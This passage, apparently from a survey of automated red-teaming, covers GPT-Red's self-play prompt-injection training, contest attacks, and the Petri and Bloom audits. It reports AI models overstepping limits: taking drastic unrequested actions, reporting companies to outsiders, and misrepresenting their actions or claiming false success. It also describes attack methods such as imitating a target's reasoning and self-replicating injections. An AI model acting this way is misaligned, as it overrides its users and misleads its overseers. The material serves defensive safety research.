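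Suppose a target refuses to explain how to commit crimes, except in a satirical opinion piece. A tester requests 100 such pieces, each about a different crime and worded differently. The prompts share few phrases and fall into many risk categories, and their embeddings would probably look varied too. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with one embedding model, prompts that used the same strategy on different topics had an average similarity of 0.35, while prompts that used different strategies on the same topic averaged 0.65. By that measure, the 100 opinion pieces would probably look far more varied than prompts that used 100 different strategies on one crime, even though the opinion pieces all work for the same reason and one repair might stop them all.

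Song and colleagues therefore removed the topic from the embeddings, as Beutel and colleagues had done, and added a bonus for strategies that were uncommon among the other prompts in the same batch. Only prompts that worked could receive either bonus. Their red-team model found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many different successful strategies as the strongest competing method.

Counting categories has its own pitfalls. If 90 of 100 failures belong to one category and the other ten to ten more, the count is 11. If the failures divide evenly among five categories, the count is only 5, although the set is better balanced. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses the Gini-Simpson index, which is the chance that two randomly drawn failures belong to different categories:

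1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of failures in category k. The index is 0.19 for the lopsided set and 0.80 for the even one.

Neither number means much without the list of categories. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that testers should report how many techniques they covered alongside the success rate, but notes that each study uses its own set of strategies. A diversity measure can also become less reliable once models are trained on it. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that red-team models could earn diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of attacks from outside the training set stopped growing. One goal of OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) is to keep a red-team model from collapsing into a single style. The next section covers training against many targets as another source of variety. None of these measures counts the failure modes that a search has missed; that requires the statistical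 methods in a later section.

### Blind spots in the instructions

The people who set up a search also limit what it can find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, the harms they named and whether they gave examples. The researchers then rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

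A red-team model wrote 100 prompts for each of the 45 versions and sent them to five targets. Everything except the instructions stayed the same. Prompts written from the broadest instructions succeeded 18.3% of the time, those from the middle level 16.1%, and those from the most detailed 17.3%. Individual results varied more than these averages. Against GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded target, prompts about physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time but those about ricin only 5.3%, so testing only ricin would have made the model look much safer.

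Instructions with examples had a higher success rate (21.7%) than those without (14.4%), while instructions that defined harm had a lower rate (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). But Feffer and colleagues took these features as they occurred in the five original texts and didn't vary them separately, so other differences between those texts may explain the results.

In the paper's statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change in the model being tested shifted them by 1.31. Upward shifts of those sizes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%. The choice of what to look for affected the result almost as much as the choice of model to test. All the testers were language models, so the size of the effect for human testers is unknown. Whatever its size, an exercise cannot show the absence of harms that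 testers were never instructed to look for, which is the paper's main warning.

### Blind spots in the format

Most of the searches above vary a prompt's request or its method of persuasion. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the requested answer. They wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful answers to choose from and no option to refuse. They tested 14 models on these questions in seven formats, from an open question to an instruction to choose an answer and describe the procedure.

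On the open questions in Chinese, GPT-4o gave harmful help 1.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 never did. When the models had to pick an answer and explain it, those rates rose to 31.0% and 72.3%, though GPT-5 reached only 1.7%. Some of these failures could have been mild, since a response counted if it chose and justified a harmful option. But on a stricter measure, which required concrete steps or other substantial help, the average across models rose from 4.7% to 53.4%.

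The listed answers seem to matter most. Removing them cut GPT-4o's rate from 31.0% to 8.7%, while removing the demand for an explanation barely changed it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with harmless ones, four models that had given substantial harmful help with 27% to 71% of the questions gave it with at most 2%.

Questions written by language models were even more effective at exposing failures. In the choose-and-explain format, Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 5.7% of the human-written Chinese questions and 99.7% of those written by GPT-5. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the generated questions may have been closer to the border of what a model should refuse and Chen and colleagues did not apply the stricter measure to them. Even so, a tester who relied on one source of questions could miss many failures.

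Some models are easy to fix once a tester has noticed the problem. Adding "I refuse to answer" as a fifth option reduced GPT-4o's failure rate in English from 34.3% to 1.3%, although Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Chen and colleagues then trained the Llama model to refuse harmful multiple-choice questions, but it began refusing harmless ones too. After they added 210 harmless questions in the same format to the training data, it refused none of the 60 harmless questions they had held back and failed on none of the 60 harmful ones.

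## Red-team models that learn against their target

Most of the red-team models described so far write a prompt without seeing how the target responds. If the reply affects the search, it does so afterwards, when training adjusts the red-team model or a program picks the next instruction. A red-team model can also work more like a human tester, who tries an input, reads the target's response, revises the input and tries again. OpenAI built GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, to work this way.

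GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, inputs that get a model to follow instructions it should not. In a direct prompt injection, a user types a message that overrides the instructions of the company running the chatbot, such as an order never to reveal a PIN. Beutel and colleagues' red-team models wrote indirect injections, which an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injections are especially dangerous for agents, models that use tools such as a browser or an email account on a user's behalf. A hijacked agent can send private files to a stranger. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on some jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to help with requests it should refuse.

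### Trying, reading and revising

The *GPT-Red* paper gives the red-team model a terminal, where it can write files and run code, and a tool for sending draft attacks to the target. A program inserts each draft at a fixed place in the target's task, such as one search result. It then returns a record of what the target did next, along with feedback from judges. The record often includes the probability the target assigned to each piece of its output, which can show that a failed draft nearly succeeded.

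In one exercise with direct injections, the target had to name the first European car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a program that tested five versions of an injection, five times each, to make the target name the second brand instead. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. GPT-Red then submitted one of the four.

A red-team model that revises its prompts can find failures in far fewer tries than one that repeats them. Suppose a prompt makes the target model fail 1% of the time. Twenty independent tries have an 18% chance of producing at least one failure. If the red-team model instead learns enough from the replies to double its chance per try after every five tries, to 2%, 4% and then 8%, twenty tries have a 54% chance.

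OpenAI's researchers used a red-team model that they had not trained for the task to attack a GPT-5-series model. The red-team model either made independent attempts or revised its attack after each reply. With the same number of queries, revising succeeded in more test cases than independent attempts did, and the gap grew as the number of queries rose.

### Training both sides at once

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which a red-team model and its targets train against each other. Each round has seven steps:

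1. A program picks a target model and a task for it, such as searching the web or fixing code.
2. The program picks the place where the attack will go and a harmful goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the target and submits a final attack. The program discards the practice runs.
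4. Automatic checks, some of them by language models, reject attacks that break the rules. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the final attack and lets the target carry on with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target carries out the harmful goal. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

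The rules in step 4 limit GPT-Red to what a real outsider could do. For example, it can change the text of one web page but not how the target's search tool works. The target must also finish its task. Otherwise, it could resist every attack by doing nothing.

The scoring still had loopholes. In one exercise, the target had instructions to avoid Unicode symbols. The red-team model asked it to reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI's researchers say their red-team models commonly exploit such ambiguous cases, so some of the "failures" these models find are faults in the scoring.

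In smaller experiments with self-play, the red-team model's success rate repeatedly rose, then dipped as the target learned to resist its latest attack. Early in training, the red-team model used crude orders to ignore earlier instructions, and later it used more elaborate attacks. Targets trained against a learning red-team model were more robust than those trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed one could revise its attacks.

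In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with a single target, the red-team model often converged on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers then added many targets, including some that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose trick A works 90% of the time on half of the targets and 10% of the time on the rest, while trick B does the reverse. A red-team model that always uses A succeeds 50% of the time. If it first probes the target to find out which trick works, it can succeed 90% of the time. With only one target, always using the better trick already gives 90%, so the model gains nothing by learning the other. Unlike the method of Hong and colleagues, which rewards novelty, this approach encourages variety without rewarding it directly.

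This approach works only if no single trick beats all the targets. To check, OpenAI's researchers trained an early red-team model against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. Many did not work on the others, so the model had adapted its attacks to the targets. The evidence that the finished GPT-Red writes varied attacks is weaker, since it comes from researchers reading its output.

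GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers cannot use it.

### How GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

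Some of that lead came from testing attacks on the target and revising them. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the human attacks when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the target, GPT-5.1, and revise, but still worse than GPT-Red.

The human attacks came from a stored dataset, and people may have written many of them for other models. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. Contestants who focused on GPT-5.1 and had as many tries as GPT-Red might have exceeded 13%. The GPT-Red researchers warn that their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red did not try.

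GPT-Red's training helped most on difficult tasks. OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios, applying what they learned in one scenario to the next. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved every goal that OpenAI had set. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The result shows that an attack found in simulation can work on a real product.

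A red-team model can learn to pursue unfamiliar goals with far less computing power. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. For each goal, a larger model wrote examples, ways to disguise the request and a scoring guide. After training, the small model was better at goals that were not in its training, some of which ordinary safety classifiers rarely cover. The researchers scored these attacks with detection programs they had not used in training, so the model is unlikely to have improved only by learning to satisfy the training judge, as Beutel and colleagues' red-team model did.

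### Training on found failures

A developer can train its next model on the failures it finds. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6, rewarding the model for ignoring the planted instructions and completing the original task. It had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in the same way for several previous models.

The model may learn to recognise the attacks it trained on but remain vulnerable to others. Samvelyan and colleagues saw this with Rainbow Teaming, when a new search still found many attacks that worked against their retrained model. A developer therefore needs to test on failures unlike those in the training data.

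OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a target, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. Training on weaker attacks evidently helped against stronger ones and in unfamiliar settings, but many attacks still worked. Scoring errors and ambiguous test cases also kept the results below 100%.

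OpenAI then let GPT-Red search for new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This cannot be compared directly with the 84% against GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios, not attempts. A few successful attempts, spread over many scenarios, could still break a large share of them. But OpenAI ran the test without its products' additional safeguards, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

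GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the human attacks in the contest dataset, although the scoring program wrongly marked one reply as a failure. This is useful evidence because GPT-Red did not write those attacks. But the attacks were old, and nobody could revise them after seeing GPT-5.6's replies.

GPT-Red supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 and then searched for new ones, so GPT-5.6 may have become better at resisting GPT-Red in particular. Training a new red-team model against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, since the new model could learn attacks that GPT-Red had no reason to learn. Training on discovered failures can also leave hidden behaviours in place, a problem discussed in a later section.

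The results for direct injections vary just as much with the choice of attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One benchmark used attacks from a red-team model that specialised in imitating the target's private reasoning, so that the target mistakes an outsider's instructions for its own thoughts. GPT-5.1 failed on 94.8% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 on 4.1%, which is still about 80 times its failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections.

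A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests or doing less. OpenAI checked for this by testing general ability and needless refusals, and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected. It has less evidence for attacks spread over many messages, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks, because GPT-Red trained less on these.

Searches are still finding new kinds of failure. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red found injections that spread like a computer worm in simulations. Agents that read one copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up. When OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026, it had seen no effects outside the simulated tools. It plans to train future models against this kind of injection.

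### Agents that look for misbehaviour

A model can also misbehave when no outsider is trying to hijack it, for example by lying to its user or resisting being shut down. Anthropic released a tool named Petri in October 2025 to look for a wide range of such behaviour. A researcher starts by describing a situation in ordinary language. A red-team model, which Anthropic calls the auditor, then writes the target's instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. If a conversation reveals nothing interesting, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge scores each conversation for qualities such as deception, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

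Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models in 111 situations. In some situations, the target worked for a fictional company and came across evidence of wrongdoing while doing a routine task, such as summarising documents. Several models tried to report the company to outsiders. Anthropic considers this inappropriate for current models, because they often have limited information and misunderstand it. Some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

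Anthropic then changed one detail at a time to find out what led to the reports. For all seven models tested, removing the target's permission to act independently produced the lowest whistleblowing score, or close to it. Models also reported less when the company's leaders were not involved. This kind of follow-up is more useful to a developer than a single bad conversation because it suggests which instructions make the behaviour likely.

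Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 situations and tested newer models. It found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes took drastic actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the user asked. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the situations could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

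Researchers also tried to make the situations in the new version more realistic, since models sometimes notice that they are in a test. They moved temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging from the conversations, one reason was that some models had missed the temptation altogether. A low score can therefore mean that the target behaved well or that it never had a real opportunity to misbehave.

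Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 it handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute developed an add-on named Dish that runs the target inside the software of a real product, with that product's instructions and tools, so the auditor plays only the human user. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. This raised the conversations' average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, without significantly changing how often the targets cheated on coding tasks.

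### From one example to many

Petri can find a behaviour nobody expected, but one example does not show how widespread it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, built *Bloom* to study a behaviour a researcher has already chosen. In Bloom, a language model first reads a description of the behaviour, along with any example conversations, and works out what to look for. It then invents many situations that might bring the behaviour out. Next, a red-team model plays the user and the tools in each situation, and finally a judge scores the target from 1 to 10.

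Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage over a long task when instructed to, trying to preserve itself, and favouring itself when making decisions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and counted how many scored at least 7. Designing and generating all four tests took a few days.

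To check that Bloom can detect a behaviour, researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to act in one of ten odd ways. Bloom's scores clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

The choice of red-team model can greatly change the result. One of the hidden instructions made the target increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 playing the user, the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by only about 1 point, while other red-team models produced differences of about 6 points. A developer who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was almost absent.

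The model that invents the situations also has biases. When the researchers asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions that leaned towards the US Democratic Party than any other model. Bloom's percentages therefore describe how often a behaviour appears in situations that a particular model invented and acted out. Like Petri's scores, they do not estimate prevalence.

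### Attacks from public contests

People can supply attacks that a red-team model would not think of. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a planted email had to make an assistant hide a message about an important deadline by marking it as read and omitting it from a summary. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, but they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly what action to cause, so they had more information than most real attackers.

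They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so people were still finding attacks that worked when the contest ended. Many of these successes, however, were variations on the same idea.

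One person wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A contest can benefit from a single inventive entrant, but its results depend heavily on who enters and what they choose to attack. The group also shows a weakness in training against many targets, since a red-team model can still do well by repeating one trick if it works on most of them.

Attacks that broke the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, transferred best to the other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, whereas none that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This gives developers a reason to search against resistant models as well as easy ones, because an attack that beats a resistant model is more likely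 to reveal a weakness that other models share.

The contest and GPT-Red's training also led to some of the same discoveries. The most successful of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified was imitating the target's private reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. OpenAI's researchers had found this technique with an early version of GPT-Red and considered it new at the time.

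Automated search is easier to repeat on every new model, and it can produce enough attacks for training. Contests have grown too. Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the 2025 contest, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts in a November 2026 contest. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.3% to 11.4%. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model.

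## Deciding which replies are failures

All the success rates in the searches and contests above depend on a judge's decision about which attempts worked. A judge raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless reply, and it misses a failure when it passes a harmful one. How often each error occurs depends on the kind of judge and the replies being judged.

### What each kind of judge can decide

A program is the most reliable way to identify a failure that leaves an exact trace. In AgentDojo, a public test of agents that use tools, a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. But even a rule like this can be too broad. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) point out in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that some attacks aim only to stop the agent from doing its job, and that AgentDojo counts these as successful whenever the user's task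 is unfinished, so an agent that got stuck for some other reason would count as hijacked.

Programs are much worse at judging meaning. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply did not begin with a stock refusal, even if it contained nothing useful. A trained classifier can recognise harm in many wordings, but only the kinds of harm it learned from its training data. Perez and colleagues' classifier learned to recognise only offensive language.

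A language model given written criteria can apply a new definition of failure without further training. Mu tested six judges on 730 replies that people had labelled. Five of the six used the same language model, so differences among those five came from their instructions and procedures. On the harder of two sets of replies, which left out plain refusals, a judge that gave one overall verdict was correct on 65% of the replies it flagged. JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, was correct on 87% of those it flagged.

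Language models used as judges also miss some kinds of failure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice on subjects like finance. They also tend to accept an agent's own account of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could detect runs in which agents falsely claimed success. When the best judge flagged 10% of all runs, it found 13% of the false claims, while flagging the same number at random would have found about 10%. A detector based on the structure of the run found 72%.

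A narrow question leaves a judge less to interpret. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had one judge decide only whether a coding agent had tried to make a locked file writable or change it by another route. The judge also marked close decisions as tough calls, so the researchers could separate them from clear ones.

People can take context into account, and researchers usually check the other judges against human labels. But people are slow and expensive, and they often disagree about borderline replies.

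### When failures are rare

Suppose a target model gives 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 are failures. A judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. It therefore flags 90 failures and 9,999 harmless replies, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

More generally, let π be the share of replies that are failures, c the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The share of its flags that are right is

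πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

If 50,000 of the million replies were failures, about 83% of the replies flagged by the same judge would be real failures. A judge can therefore do well on a test set full of failures and be nearly useless on ordinary conversations. It can also become less useful as a developer repairs the model, because a smaller share of the replies it flags will be real failures.

Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect using detectors of hijacked agents. In the 11 earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. If half the runs were attacks, 80% of the alerts from one of their own detectors would be correct. At an attack rate of 2%, that detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

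A tester can reduce the false alarms by having a second, more careful judge check the flagged replies. The second judge in the table, which continues the invented example, has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently.

| | Real failures | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first judge | 90 | 9,999 |
| Flagged by both judges | 81 | 100 |

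A person now has 181 replies to read instead of 10,089. If the second judge costs 100 times as much per reply as the first, adding it roughly doubles the cost of judging, whereas running it on all the replies would multiply the cost by 100. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a filter for live conversations that added 23.7% to computing costs, and a new two-stage version that adds about 1%.

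The saving shrinks if the first judge flags too many harmless replies. In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), only 8% of the samples had defects, but the first stage also flagged 49% of the good ones, so 53% of all samples went on to the second stage. The two judges also need to make different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that judges from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second judge in the example repeated all of the first one's false alarms, a person would still have about 10,000 harmless replies to read.

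Staging also adds misses, because the second judge misses nine failures on top of the 10 that the first judge missed. Misses are harder to find than false alarms. The first judge's 10 are scattered among the 989,911 replies it passed, and a person would have to read about 256,000 of those, picked at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

To count the failures a judge misses, people have to label some of the replies it passed. In *SARSteer* (2025), annotators who could not see the judge's verdicts labeled 500 replies. The judge had missed three harmful replies and raised 43 false alarms, all on replies in which the model refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger.

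### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

A search keeps whatever the judge flags, including false alarms. Suppose a target model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the judge's mistakes are independent, 100 tries at one request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people confirmed only 1,437 (22%) of 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from attacks on four models. One attack made random changes to the characters in a prompt and collected up to 10,000 replies per request. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request, since one alone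 is weak evidence.

Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a selection of these replies, half of them harmful and half harmless. That result understates how well they would do on ordinary replies, because another judge had already flagged every reply in the selection. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

Training a model or rewriting prompts to score well with a judge can exploit the judge's mistakes more directly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote a model's instructions so that the model's explanations always included terms the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the added wording meant nothing. A tester can guard against this by scoring the final results with a judge that was not used in the search, as Padmakumar and colleagues did,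 and by rejecting invalid attacks, as OpenAI did when training GPT-Red.

### From 312 apparent failures to 19

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, checked by hand every failure that their automatic judges reported. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 behave as their developers' safety documents say. They started with 97 requests about self-harm, violence and bias that a model should refuse. Both models refused more than 95% of them. A program then edited the requests, for example by swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing, or replacing one ethnic group with another. The researchers sent 1,836 edited versions to both models.

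Three automatic judges voted on whether each reply was a refusal. In 312 cases, a model had refused the original request but, according to the vote, complied with an edited version. Three researchers then checked whether each edited prompt was still a harmful request with the same intent. If it was, they also checked whether the model had really complied.

| Result of the human check | Cases |
|---|---|
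| The edit had removed the harmful intent | 159 |
| No agreement about the intent | 18 |
| The reply did not really comply | 94 |
| Unclear, or no agreement, whether the reply complied | 22 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |

More than half of the cases were excluded because of the prompt, before anyone considered the reply. Most edits kept the harmful intent (89% in a sample of 150 edited prompts), but only 28% of the 312 cases did. A model is more likely to answer a request if an edit has accidentally made it harmless, so searching for refusals that turn into answers disproportionately finds bad edits.

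Repeating the prompts did not expose these errors. The researchers sent each of the 312 prompts four more times, and the judges again counted about 80% of the replies as compliance. Repetition can show whether a failure was a single unlucky reply, but it can't detect a faulty prompt or a mistake that a judge makes every time.

The automatic judges put the failure rate at 9.1% for edited versions of requests that the models had originally refused. Counting only confirmed failures lowers the rate to 0.6%. The true rate may be higher, because nobody checked the replies that the judges had counted as refusals. Although rare, the 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine documented claims that the researchers could test in this way.

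Human reviewers can also disagree about which replies are failures. One original request asked for slurs to use against Black people, and an edited version asked what slurs "will be used" against Asian Americans. Claude Opus 4.8 listed slurs in all five runs. Moshood and colleagues count this as a failure, but one could read the edited prompt as a question about abuse that people face. The three researchers' agreement on the 312 cases was 0.557, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

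### Eight judges on the same replies

Many studies never say what they count as harmful. Of the 76 papers on red teaming that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, 23 gave no definition and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on an existing model to decide.

To see how much the choice of judge matters, researchers sent 520 harmful requests to two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using two attacks on each model. One attack, GCG, added a computer-generated string of text to each request. The other changed the model's internal workings to suppress refusals. Each of eight judges then assessed all 2,080 replies.

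One researcher used a written rule to label the 1,040 replies to GCG. For serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, an attack succeeded if the reply gave steps towards the goal, even steps that might not work. A reply that agreed to explain bomb-making but then gave a recipe for sauce did not count. For less serious requests, such as those for fake news, the reply also had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. By this rule, 48 of the attacks succeeded.

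| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, score from 0 to 10, with criteria | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 |

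The 1-to-5 judge gave the same overall success rate as the human labels, 4.6%, because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancelled out. A judge can therefore get the overall rate right while misjudging many individual replies. The rate also depended on the cutoff, since 4.6% of replies scored at least 3 but only 1.3% scored 5.

Two of the judges ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders for safety. GCG's success rate was 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to tell the models apart. The HarmBench classifier missed many Llama 3 replies containing misinformation, and OpenAI Moderation flagged Llama 3's refusals to help with bombs and other weapons. However, the attack on the model's internals was more successful than GCG by at least 58 percentage points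 under all eight judges, so a large enough difference can show up whichever judge is used.

The human labels serve as a reference, but they can be wrong. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work but may accept a false claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

### Comparing two attack success rates

Two studies can report different attack success rates because they used different prompts or defined success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one prompt in a set of 160 supposedly harmful ones asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it wouldn't violate the policies it was meant to test, on any reasonable reading of them. Even when a request is harmful, a model may answer it with something useless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that attacks which get past a model's safety training tend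 to make the model less capable, so a judge that looks only for refusals will overstate their success.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 prompts to a Llama 2 model unchanged, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 elaborate attacks had scored 88% in an earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but the attack may have added little to repetition.

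Judges can also be more accurate on one model's replies than on another's. If a is the true success rate with one reply per prompt, the reported rate will on average be

ca + f(1 − a)

Suppose attacks on models A and B both succeed half the time. For A, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones. For B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but its labels give an attack success rate of 46% for A and 60% for B.

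Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how to correct for these errors. People label a sample of replies, the researcher estimates c and f from it, and the corrected rate is

(reported rate − f) / (c − f)

This gives 50% for both A and B. The formula works poorly when failures are rare. In the example with a million replies, the judge flags 1.0089% of them, and the formula recovers the true 100 failures if the researcher estimates f at exactly 1%, but gives about 1,200 if the estimate is 0.9%. The labelled sample also has to resemble the replies under test. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with people 80% of the time on the cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.

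For readers to compare two attack success rates, both reports need to state:

- the prompts, how the researchers chose them, and the written definition of success
- the number of attempts per prompt, the sampling settings, and whether the rate counts successful replies or prompts with at least one success
- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff
- the judge's rates of misses and false alarms, separately for each target model and attack
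- the margin of error, and any correction for the judge's mistakes

If two failure rates are based on different prompts, definitions or attempts, reporting these differences shows only that the rates are not comparable. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports much of this information about its judge. The researchers give the version of Claude they used and its temperature. They also had another company's model rescore 250 of the replies and had a person label 185 without seeing the judge's verdicts.

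## Collecting failures after release

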